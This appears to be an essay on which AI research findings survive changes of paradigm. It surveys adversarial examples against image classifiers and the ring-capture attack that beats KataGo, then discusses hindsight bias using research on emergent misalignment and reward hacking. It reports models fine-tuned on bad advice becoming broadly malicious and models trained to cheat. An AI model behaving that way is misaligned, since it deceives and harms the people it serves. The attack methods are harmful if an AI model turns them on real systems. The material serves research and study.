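Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, stress that an adversarial example must cause a mistake, not just a disagreement with people, and that the change need not be invisible. It can be hard to decide what counts as a mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) found that some changes within the usual limit of 8 steps also alter what people see. Both the model and most human observers took one altered house for a road, yet a standard benchmark would count the model's answer as an error.

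### Fragile features in the training pictures

The best-known explanation for adversarial examples is that the data causes them. Suppose, using invented figures, that shape tells a dog from a cat 90% of the time and a faint texture does so 95% of the time. A small change to the pixels can reverse the texture but not the shape. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the texture, so reversing the texture can change its answer from "dog" to "cat".

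In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) make this precise for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every picture. The texture is useful but not robust.

To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They chose a target class for each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.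 They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target for each picture | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the network learned a good deal about normal pictures from the altered ones. The last row is the stronger evidence, although its figures are lower. If every picture of a dog were labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats. To classify real dogs correctly, it had to learn from the tiny alterations.

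In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a network that already resisted attacks to rebuild the training pictures so that they contained mainly robust features. A new network trained normally on these pictures was much harder to fool.

This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably learn the same fragile features, so an alteration that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

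Critics have found gaps in the account. Gabriel Goh showed that a network can get a little accuracy in the random-target experiment from robust features that leak into the altered pictures. This is less of a problem for the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class. More seriously, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" because they do not directly use features of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have other causes, but argue that useful fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

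The experiments do not show whether the fragile features are inherited. Some may be real regularities, such as fur textures, that any large collection of animal photographs would contain. Others may come from how people chose, framed or compressed these particular pictures. Every network also learned by gradient descent, and networks trained with a different optimizer might not have learned the same features.

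### Features that share too little space

Since 2025, several papers have looked for the cause inside the network. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. This is called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, and the directions have length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum over the other features is interference. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many. Twenty unrelated features, each with strength 0.5 and an overlap of 0.1 with "cat", add 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "cat".

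*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small networks trained on artificial data. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely matched the direction the formula predicts.

The experiments also varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, networks that differed only in their random starting values arranged their features differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Strong correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement, and transfer rose to 98%. Vulnerability and transfer can therefore have different causes. In these networks, crowding produced the vulnerability, and shared data made the attacks transfer. Transfer between two classifiers is evidence that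 they have something in common, but it does little to explain why either is vulnerable.

Limited space is a plausible pressure, because anyone starting afresh would also build finite networks. But the evidence is much weaker for realistic systems. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that training a network to resist attacks reduced superposition in toy models and, by an indirect measure, in a real image classifier. They could not test whether changing superposition affects robustness in the real classifier, because nobody knows how to adjust its superposition directly. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

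The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack in. It still calls the origins of adversarial examples an open area of research.

### Changing the objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average error on unaltered pictures, so it treats a fragile feature as no worse than a robust one. Adversarial training changes the objective to

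average of max L(x + δ, y),

where L is the error and the maximum is over all allowed alterations δ. The network now learns from the worst version of each picture.

Adversarial training helps only partly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. The best correctly classified 79.7% of normal images and 62.3% of attacked images, with attacks limited to 4 brightness steps.

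They also generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on images designed to make it disagree with another. This result is largely built into the design, because every human choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers and the average therefore has to be 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Training against small alterations therefore does not seem to make a network sort pictures the way people do.

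### Learners without gradient descent

There is a good theoretical case that the optimizer contributes to adversarial vulnerability. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, favours fragile solutions in certain two-layer networks even when robust ones exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for clustered data, where the bias that makes networks fragile also prevents harmful overfitting. But *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) shows that networks whose parameters stay close to their random starting values remain vulnerable whichever algorithm trains them.

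Experiments can remove gradient descent altogether. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained several kinds of classifier on the MNIST digits and tested each on pictures altered to fool the others. Two of the classifiers, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, do not use gradient descent. The decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no training phase and assigns each picture the label of the most similar stored picture.

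The decision tree was the easiest to fool, getting between 47% and 89% of the transferred pictures wrong, depending on which classifier they came from. The deep network got between 1% and 38% wrong, and the nearest-neighbour classifier was also fairly resistant. The alterations were large, up to a quarter of the full brightness range at each pixel in the attacks on the neural network. But Papernot and colleagues also attacked the tree directly, by finding a nearby branch that ends in a different answer and changing only the pixels that lead there, which took much smaller changes. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) confirms that tree-based models are vulnerable to direct attack.

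Nearest-neighbour classifiers are a less clear case. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that they kept 78% accuracy on MNIST against alterations that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. An attack designed specifically for nearest neighbours produced digits that began to look like the digit it was aiming for, and an image that really looks like the target digit is not an adversarial example by the usual definition.

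Theory suggests that a nearest-neighbor classifier's resistance to adversarial examples depends on how many neighbors it uses. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) studies classifiers that take a vote among the k most similar examples. Where the correct label is uncertain, examples of both classes lie close together, so if k stays fixed as the dataset grows, a tiny change to the input becomes enough to change the vote. If k grows quickly enough with the dataset, the classifier becomes about as robust as the best possible one.

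A different learning rule can also make a neural network more robust. *SoftHebb* (2021) trained networks with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, these networks resisted attacks much better than networks trained by backpropagation. The Hebbian networks also learned without labels, so the objective changed along with the optimizer.

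Models can therefore be vulnerable without gradient descent, though it may well affect how vulnerable they are. All these learners used the same images as the networks, so the shared data could still explain why the trees failed.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has no training data, optimizer or objective. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved that a small change to the input can still reverse the sign of such a network's output. For an input with d values and length √d, a change of length about 1 is usually enough. That is about 1/√d of the input's length, or 1% when d is 10,000. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers, and *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random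 Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found the same 1/√d pattern in experiments.

A weighted sum shows why the number of inputs matters. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose each pixel has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.78. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by only about 0.03.

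Any system that adds up many small signals faces this problem. But an untrained network has no task, so a reversed output is not a mistake. A trained network could in principle learn to ignore the sensitive directions, and these proofs do not rule that out.

### A Go program that never studied human games

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned through self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its designers added some hand-made inputs, such as a map of stones that a ladder can capture, but it did not need human games.

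Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of the games, and used about 14% as much computation in training as KataGo had. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. At that setting, KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. With ten million steps per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

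Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned this strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

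The same adversary, without further training, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for an opponent that loses to amateurs. Both programs follow the same basic recipe as AlphaZero, and this shared lineage could explain why the attack transferred.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped beating the new networks, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, and found an adversary that could still beat each one.

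| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. All the other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. The defences did make attacks require more compute. One new adversary beat the network from the nine rounds 81% of the time at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096.

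The last row is a test of the architecture. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from scratch through self-play, and it had the same weakness. They conclude that the cause is probably either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. Self-play is a plausible cause because a program that plays only against itself may never see a strategy it would not choose.

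These results show that a learner trained without human data can still have failures that are easy to trigger repeatedly. It is less clear whether these are the same failures that image classifiers have. The adversary makes ordinary legal moves, with no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attack may change an image. People can also see and understand the ring of stones that KataGo misjudges.

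### People shown altered pictures

Of the learners researchers have tested, people differ most from image classifiers. Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer to each that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The alterations were as large as 32 brightness steps, enough for people to notice. As a control, they flipped the alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps the amount of noise but spoils the attack.

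*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that people's error rates in this kind of experiment were 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% interval) with the alterations than with the flipped control. However, the alterations might just have hidden the parts of the picture that people needed.

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with no time limit. They showed people two differently altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. People favoured the version that the network scored as more cat-like. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, the 95% intervals for the bias lay between 3 and 7 percentage points above chance. The alterations ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and larger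 ones had more effect.

People and networks therefore seem sensitive to some of the same faint patterns. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute this to statistical regularities in natural images more than to the details of the network. But the effect in people is a slight preference in a forced choice, whereas a network will label an elephant a clock with high confidence. The experiments also cannot show how vulnerable people would be to an attack designed for them, because nobody can calculate gradients through a human brain.

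*Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that people were mostly making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. It reports that agreement with the networks fell almost to chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

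### No case removes every factor

| Learner | What it lacks | What it shares with ordinary image classifiers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on rebuilt pictures | Most fragile features | Gradient descent, objective | Less vulnerable |
| Adversarially trained network | Average-case objective | Pictures, gradient descent | Less vulnerable |
| Decision tree | Gradient descent, neural network | Pictures and labels | Vulnerable |
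| Nearest neighbours | Gradient descent, neural network | Pictures and labels | More resistant, at least on digits |
| KataGo | Human games | Gradient descent, neural network | Loses to very weak players |
| Untrained network | Data, optimizer, objective | Neural network, many inputs | Output reverses, but there is no task |
| People | The network's training set and, as far as anyone knows, its optimizer | The visual world, human categories | Slight bias |

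Untrained networks and people come closest to removing all the shared factors at once, but they also provide the weakest versions of the finding. The clear failures all come from learners that kept an important factor. Decision trees kept the human pictures and labels, and KataGo kept gradient descent. As in the earlier example of crossed factors, these two cases together don't show that neither factor matters, since either might be enough to produce the failures by itself.

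The term "adversarial example" probably also covers several phenomena. Fragile features explain why a network can learn from altered pictures, but they don't explain Nakkiran's examples, which a network can't learn from. Small signals adding up can explain why an untrained network's output reverses, but KataGo's ring is not a small signal. Stevinson and colleagues say that no single explanation accounts for all adversarial vulnerability.

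How far the finding has survived therefore depends on how one states it. The claim that tiny changes fool a classifier and transfer to others has strong support among image classifiers, where shared data is a likely reason for the transfer. A broader claim, that a learner that performs very well on average still has failures that a targeted search can find with relatively little compute, also covers KataGo. To test whether such failures depend on gradient descent, researchers could evolve a strong game player without gradients or human games, then train an adversary against it. If the adversary reliably beat the evolved player but lost to amateurs, that would show that this kind of failure requires neither human data nor gradient descent.

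## Explaining the survivors after the fact

Researchers looked for adversarial examples in decision trees, Go programs and people because the finding was already famous. Many other findings from the same years have been forgotten, and nobody looks for them in new systems. An explanation based on a list of survivors therefore relies on a biased sample.

### Twenty findings and three shifts

Suppose researchers report 20 findings about one paradigm, and each has a 50% chance of recurring after any change of paradigm, independently of everything else. After three changes, the expected number of survivors is 20 × (1/2)³ = 2.5. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%, and the chance that three or more survive is 46%. These survivors have no common cause. But someone who had heard only of them would see that they recurred after all three changes, and might look for a deep reason.

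Now suppose that four of the 20 findings are convergent and always survive. On average, six findings then survive all three changes: these four, and two of the other 16 by luck. But 48 findings that could survive only by luck would also leave six on average, so the number of survivors is hard to interpret without the number of failures.

Hindsight biases explanations of why a finding survived. People remember the finding because it lasted, and they restate it more broadly until the old and new cases match. They then choose a shared factor or a pressure that fits the restated version. Findings that didn't recur go uncounted because people have little reason to write about them.

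Restating findings more broadly can more than triple the expected number of survivors, even though the systems behave exactly as before. If a broader description lets half of the findings that would have failed at each change pass, the pass rate rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The expected number of survivors then rises from 2.5 to 20 × (3/4)³ = 8.4.

It can be hard to tell whether a description has widened. The first experiments on emergent misalignment used insecure code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wanted a clearer effect in small open models, so they trained them on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 6% in the best earlier open model to 40%.

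A commenter objected that the test questions are also requests for advice, so the new training was much closer to the test than training on code had been. In the commenter's view, the two sets of experiments showed a weak effect across very different kinds of material and a strong effect within one kind. The team replied that it counts each subject as a separate domain, and that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting murder is a big step. Both definitions of a domain are reasonable, but the strong effect counts as a recurrence of the original finding only under the team's.

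*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ markedly in which behaviours changed. Two experiments may therefore report the same finding even though their models went wrong in different ways.

### Hindsight and a result that nobody expected

In Baruch Fischhoff's classic experiments on hindsight, people read about an event such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and some were also told how it had supposedly ended. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of the 1975 paper) reports that people who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely than people who weren't told, even when the reported outcome was false. They also changed their minds about which details in the description were relevant. Most were unaware of these effects, so they overestimated what they would have known without being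 told.

Attempts to replicate the original experiments on hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success, a 2021 study with 890 people. But researchers have since found the bias in many other settings, and warning people about it does little to reduce it.

Two paradigms have many ingredients in common, and after a finding recurs, one of these shared ingredients can look as if it had always been the obvious cause. Steinhardt concedes that such mechanisms are often obvious only in hindsight. This counts against his own method, because a mechanism that nobody can see in advance can't help anyone predict which findings will last.

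Emergent misalignment is a rare case in which researchers checked what people expected. Before publishing, the team behind the original paper described the experiment to other researchers and asked them to predict the result, without revealing that it was surprising. Team member Owain Evans recalls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that respondents to this small survey did not expect the result, and that he knew of no theory that had predicted it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, describe the survey as pre-registered, meaning its plan was recorded beforehand, and say that the experts failed to predict the result.

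The paper came out in February 2025. In an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) suggested that each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious, because a malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code. Nothing in the training examples pushes the other way. This explanation may well be right, but the survey is evidence that it was not obvious beforehand. Evans ended the talk by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such behaviours.

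### Fitting the story to the result

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. Readers then believe the hypothesis passed a test, although the researchers chose it because it fitted the results.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that the problem can arise without dishonesty, even when a researcher runs only one analysis. If the researcher would have run a different and equally sensible analysis had the data come out differently, chance patterns have many ways to look like findings. Gelman and Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

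Measuring emergent misalignment involves many choices that researchers could reasonably make differently. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of model answers in several ways. The share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged the answers and whether a score exactly at the cutoff counted. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Researchers who expect the effect to recur and researchers who doubt it could each reasonably choose a judge whose scores support their view.

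The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the choice of questions. The commenter on Turner and colleagues' work noted that the original GPT-4o model, trained on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to 20% of the questions in the paper's main set but only 5.7% of those in a pre-registered set. A comparison model that had learned to accept harmful requests gave misaligned answers to 5.2% of the pre-registered questions. However, Evans reports that the two models behaved very differently on other tests, and that the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests.

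Evolutionary biologists had this argument in 1979, when Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized colleagues for explaining every trait as an adaptation. When one adaptive story failed, these colleagues tried another and rarely asked whether the trait was an adaptation at all. Gould and Lewontin compared traits that are not adaptations to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left over when builders set a dome on rounded arches. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them.

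After a finding survives a change of paradigm, researchers can explain its survival by saying that any capable learner would arrive at it. They can also say that it came from something the paradigms share, since successive paradigms always have something in common.

A single factor can even seem to explain opposite results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a 2026 study, taught Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b to cheat. Its team had thought that a greater variety of tricks would make a model generalize more broadly, because it couldn't just memorize a few. When the models showed almost no broad misalignment, the team suggested that the variety might have prevented it, but variety could also have explained broad misalignment if it had appeared.

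### Failures that stay unpublished

A commenter on the same study wrote that several private attempts to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack rewards had failed, some before Anthropic published its success. The researchers never published these failures, so the few successes are better known. Another participant mentioned similar unpublished results of their own, though with less confidence.

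Even moderately selective publication can make an effect look more common than it is. Suppose 20 teams try to produce an effect and four succeed. If all four successes are published but only a quarter of the 16 failures are, readers see four successes and four failures. The effect seems to occur half the time, when the true rate is 20%.

The comment gives no numbers, and it is one person's recollection. Some of the failed attempts may have used too little training, in which case they are weak evidence against the effect, but readers could judge this only if the teams had published what they did. The earlier calculations of how strongly a recurrence favours convergence assumed that people report failures as readily as successes, and in this case they apparently didn't.

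### Does predicting a fact count for more?

A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the argument over which counts for more back to William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought a theory couldn't correctly predict a surprising result by chance, while Mill thought such successes should impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that the timing is irrelevant. He thought a hypothesis proposed before seeing the data is stronger because the people who propose it usually have some other reason to believe it.

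Two examples support opposite conclusions. In the first, from Colin Howson, someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and 30% of the draws are black. They propose that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it came straight from them.

In the second example, from Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another person calls all 100 tosses in advance, with heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person's prediction of heads more. Maher argues that the 99 correct calls show that this person has a reliable method.

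Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a faulty method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents in the data as well as the underlying pattern. This applies to both examples. The urn hypothesis has one adjustable number and a great many draws to set it, so it can overfit only slightly, whereas the person who recites 99 tosses has, in effect, adjusted 99 separate guesses to match 99 results.

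An explanation of why an AI finding lasted can easily fit by chance, because there are few paradigms and many possible causes. Suppose a finding appears in some of five paradigms but not in others, and separate coin tosses determine whether each of 20 ingredients is present in each paradigm. The chance that a particular ingredient matches the finding's pattern exactly is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 47%. A researcher who searches for a perfect match will therefore find one about half the time, even if none of the ingredients is related to the finding.

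Whether a theory predicts a finding or merely accommodates it depends more on whether the finding was used to build the theory than on which came first. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the example of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about its peculiarities long before Einstein, but he apparently didn't use them to construct general relativity, so philosophers often count them as a successful prediction. An explanation of why AI findings last could likewise get credit for predicting old findings that weren't used to develop it. It is hard to show that they weren't used, because anyone who works on the question already knows the famous cases.

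Dellsén also argues that accommodation has an advantage. Nobody can have faked or adjusted data to suit a hypothesis that didn't exist yet, whereas a scientist who has published a prediction has a motive to make it come true. The early papers on adversarial examples are safe from this suspicion because they weren't written to show that the finding would outlast image classifiers. A forecast about emergent misalignment is open to it because the measured rate depends so much on the judge.

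### Scoring Steinhardt's predictions

Steinhardt chose his examples in 2022 partly because they had already lasted, so their earlier record can't test his argument. Their record since then is a fairer test, although he didn't say what would count as failure.

| Prediction in 2022 | Record to 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples will persist | Leading robust image classifiers and Go programs still fail under attack | Correct |
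| Any solution will rely heavily on adversarial training | Adversarial training helps, but attackers still get through | Undecided |
| More pretraining will reduce the need for task-specific examples in almost any domain, even after new abilities emerge | Language models still learn from a few examples, even when their pretraining text is all from before 1931 | Correct for language, less clear elsewhere |
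| In unfamiliar situations, proficient networks will pick from a small range of plausible behaviours | Different kinds of narrow bad training lead to the same general misalignment | Partly supported |
| Weak signals will be enough to steer them towards the intended behaviour | A few thousand examples can also steer them towards behaviour that nobody intended | Doubtful |

The last two rows concern out-of-distribution behaviour. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal representation of general misalignment. This supports the view that networks have only a few natural ways to generalize.

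But Steinhardt also drew a hopeful conclusion from this. He expected "do what humans actually want" to be among those few ways, so developers would need little extra information to select it. Emergent misalignment suggests that general malice is also among them, and that developers can select it by accident. The surveyed experts did not predict this, though they presumably knew a good deal about how networks generalize.

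Steinhardt limited his prediction to reasonably diverse training data but never defined "reasonably diverse", so a defender could use the condition to excuse almost any failure. A defender could argue, for example, that 6,000 examples of insecure code are not diverse enough. Steinhardt's score of 8 out of 10 has the same weakness, because he gave no procedure for measuring it.

The correct predictions also deserve less credit the safer they were. If preference-tuned assistants and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks count as two changes of paradigm since 2022, and each of three claims had an independent 50% chance of surviving each change, all three would survive both only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). With a 90% chance each time, all three would survive 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The chance for "Adversarial examples will persist" was probably closer to 90%, since nobody in 2022 had a good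 defence. Steinhardt's record is respectable, but it is weak evidence that he had a method for identifying findings that last.

### In defence of looking back

New predictions take a long time to test. AI has had perhaps half a dozen paradigms, nobody can rerun its history, and without studying the past, researchers would have little idea which findings to make predictions about. Gupta and colleagues therefore accept that exploratory work is valuable if researchers label it as exploratory. They also think early evidence of a dangerous behaviour can justify monitoring and further investigation before anyone understands the cause.

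An explanation invented after the fact can still be tested if it names a mechanism, because it implies the results of experiments that nobody has run yet. Research on emergent misalignment provides several examples.

Evans and his colleagues found that base models, which have not had the training that makes assistants well behaved, also became misaligned. They were, if anything, worse than the assistants when asked questions in the same format. The effect is therefore not a by-product of that training, though some people had suspected it was.

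A popular explanation with better support is that a model can become generally bad more easily than it can become bad in one narrow way. Soligo and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that made it learn only the narrow behaviour, then compared that solution with the general one. The general solution fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances, as the explanation implied.

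A third explanation is that models become misaligned because they were trained on so many stories about bad AI. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each of their four pretrained models on three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. All four became misaligned every time, including the one pretrained on filtered text and the one pretrained on extra stories about well-behaved AI. Explicit text about AI therefore does not seem necessary for misalignment. But the filter was imperfect and left in writing about wicked people, so the broader explanation that models imitate bad characters from human text is still possible.

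Experiments can also show that there was nothing to explain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of this quick recovery was due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned and well behaved again repeatedly. Without that check, one could easily have explained the recovery by supposing, for example, that good behaviour is a model's natural state.

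These interventions are much better evidence than a plausible story. But they test a mechanism only in today's language models, and the next paradigm may lack the parts that mechanism depends on.

### Writing the forecast down first

The best protection against hindsight is to record, before the paradigm changes, a dated prediction of what will happen to each finding and why. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *Alignment Forecasting* that such forecasts are possible on a smaller scale. They wrote more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a kind of bad behaviour, such as deception. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

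Leading language models were poor at predicting whether a behaviour would increase. One measure of skill is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the behaviour increased than to a random case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A forecaster that Chen and colleagues built for the purpose scored 0.80, on datasets it had not seen and on models stronger than those it had learned from. Its average squared error was 0.134. This is a modest improvement on always answering "22%", the approximate share of cases where the behaviour increased, which would give an error of about 0.17. The questions are also easier than predicting across a change of paradigm, because they all concern fine-tuned language models, which keep the same optimizer and much the same pretraining.

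A record for a larger change needs at least four entries: the exact finding, the factor thought to be responsible, the expected result if that factor is removed, and what would count as failure. The example below concerns emergent misalignment in talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, and its web-trained counterpart. The thresholds and probabilities are illustrative.

| Entry | Example |
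|---|---|
| Finding | After fine-tuning on harmful medical and household advice, a language model gives more misaligned answers on unrelated subjects |
| Change | Text from before 1931 replaces web text |
| Factor thought responsible | Text written since 1931, including the web and most writing about AI |
| Measurement | 200 questions, one judge and one cutoff, chosen beforehand; each model's increase is relative to a copy fine-tuned on harmless advice, averaged over five runs |
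| Expected result without the factor | talkie's increase is less than half of its twin's |
| Failure of the explanation | talkie's increase is at least 80% of its twin's |
| No verdict | Anything in between; no increase in the twin; or talkie fails to learn the advice or answers incoherently |
| Forecast | 25% expected result, 50% failure, 25% no verdict |

Most of the entries rule out a way of explaining away the result afterwards. The copy fine-tuned on harmless advice is included because even innocuous training can produce some answers that a judge calls misaligned. Choosing the judge and cutoff beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting the rate later. Both models should be the versions from before any conversational training, and the harmful advice has to be recognizable as harmful to a reader in 1930. The forecast treats failure as more likely because filtering out text about AI did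 not prevent the effect in the models that Tice and colleagues trained.

If the explanation failed, text written since 1931 would not be necessary for the effect. Older writing about villains might be enough to produce it, or it might not depend on writing about villains at all. The result would not establish convergence, because talkie also learned from human text by gradient descent.

The "no verdict" entry matters more when the change of paradigm is larger. A system that learns only from its own experience, without any language, can't answer the 200 questions. Unless the record lists this case as "no verdict" in advance, someone could later report that emergent misalignment had disappeared in the new paradigm.

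The record of a single finding can test only the explanation given for that finding. Researchers would have to classify a whole batch before a change of paradigm to test whether they can tell inherited findings from convergent ones. Suppose they label ten findings as convergent and ten as dependent on a factor that the new paradigm will drop. Afterwards, nine of the first ten survive and three of the second. If the labels were unrelated to survival and the findings were independent, a split at least this favourable would occur only about 1% of the time. Someone who sorted the same 20 findings after the change could call all 12 survivors convergent and all eight failures inherited, but this perfect score would be no evidence of an ability to tell them apart, because the outcomes were already known.
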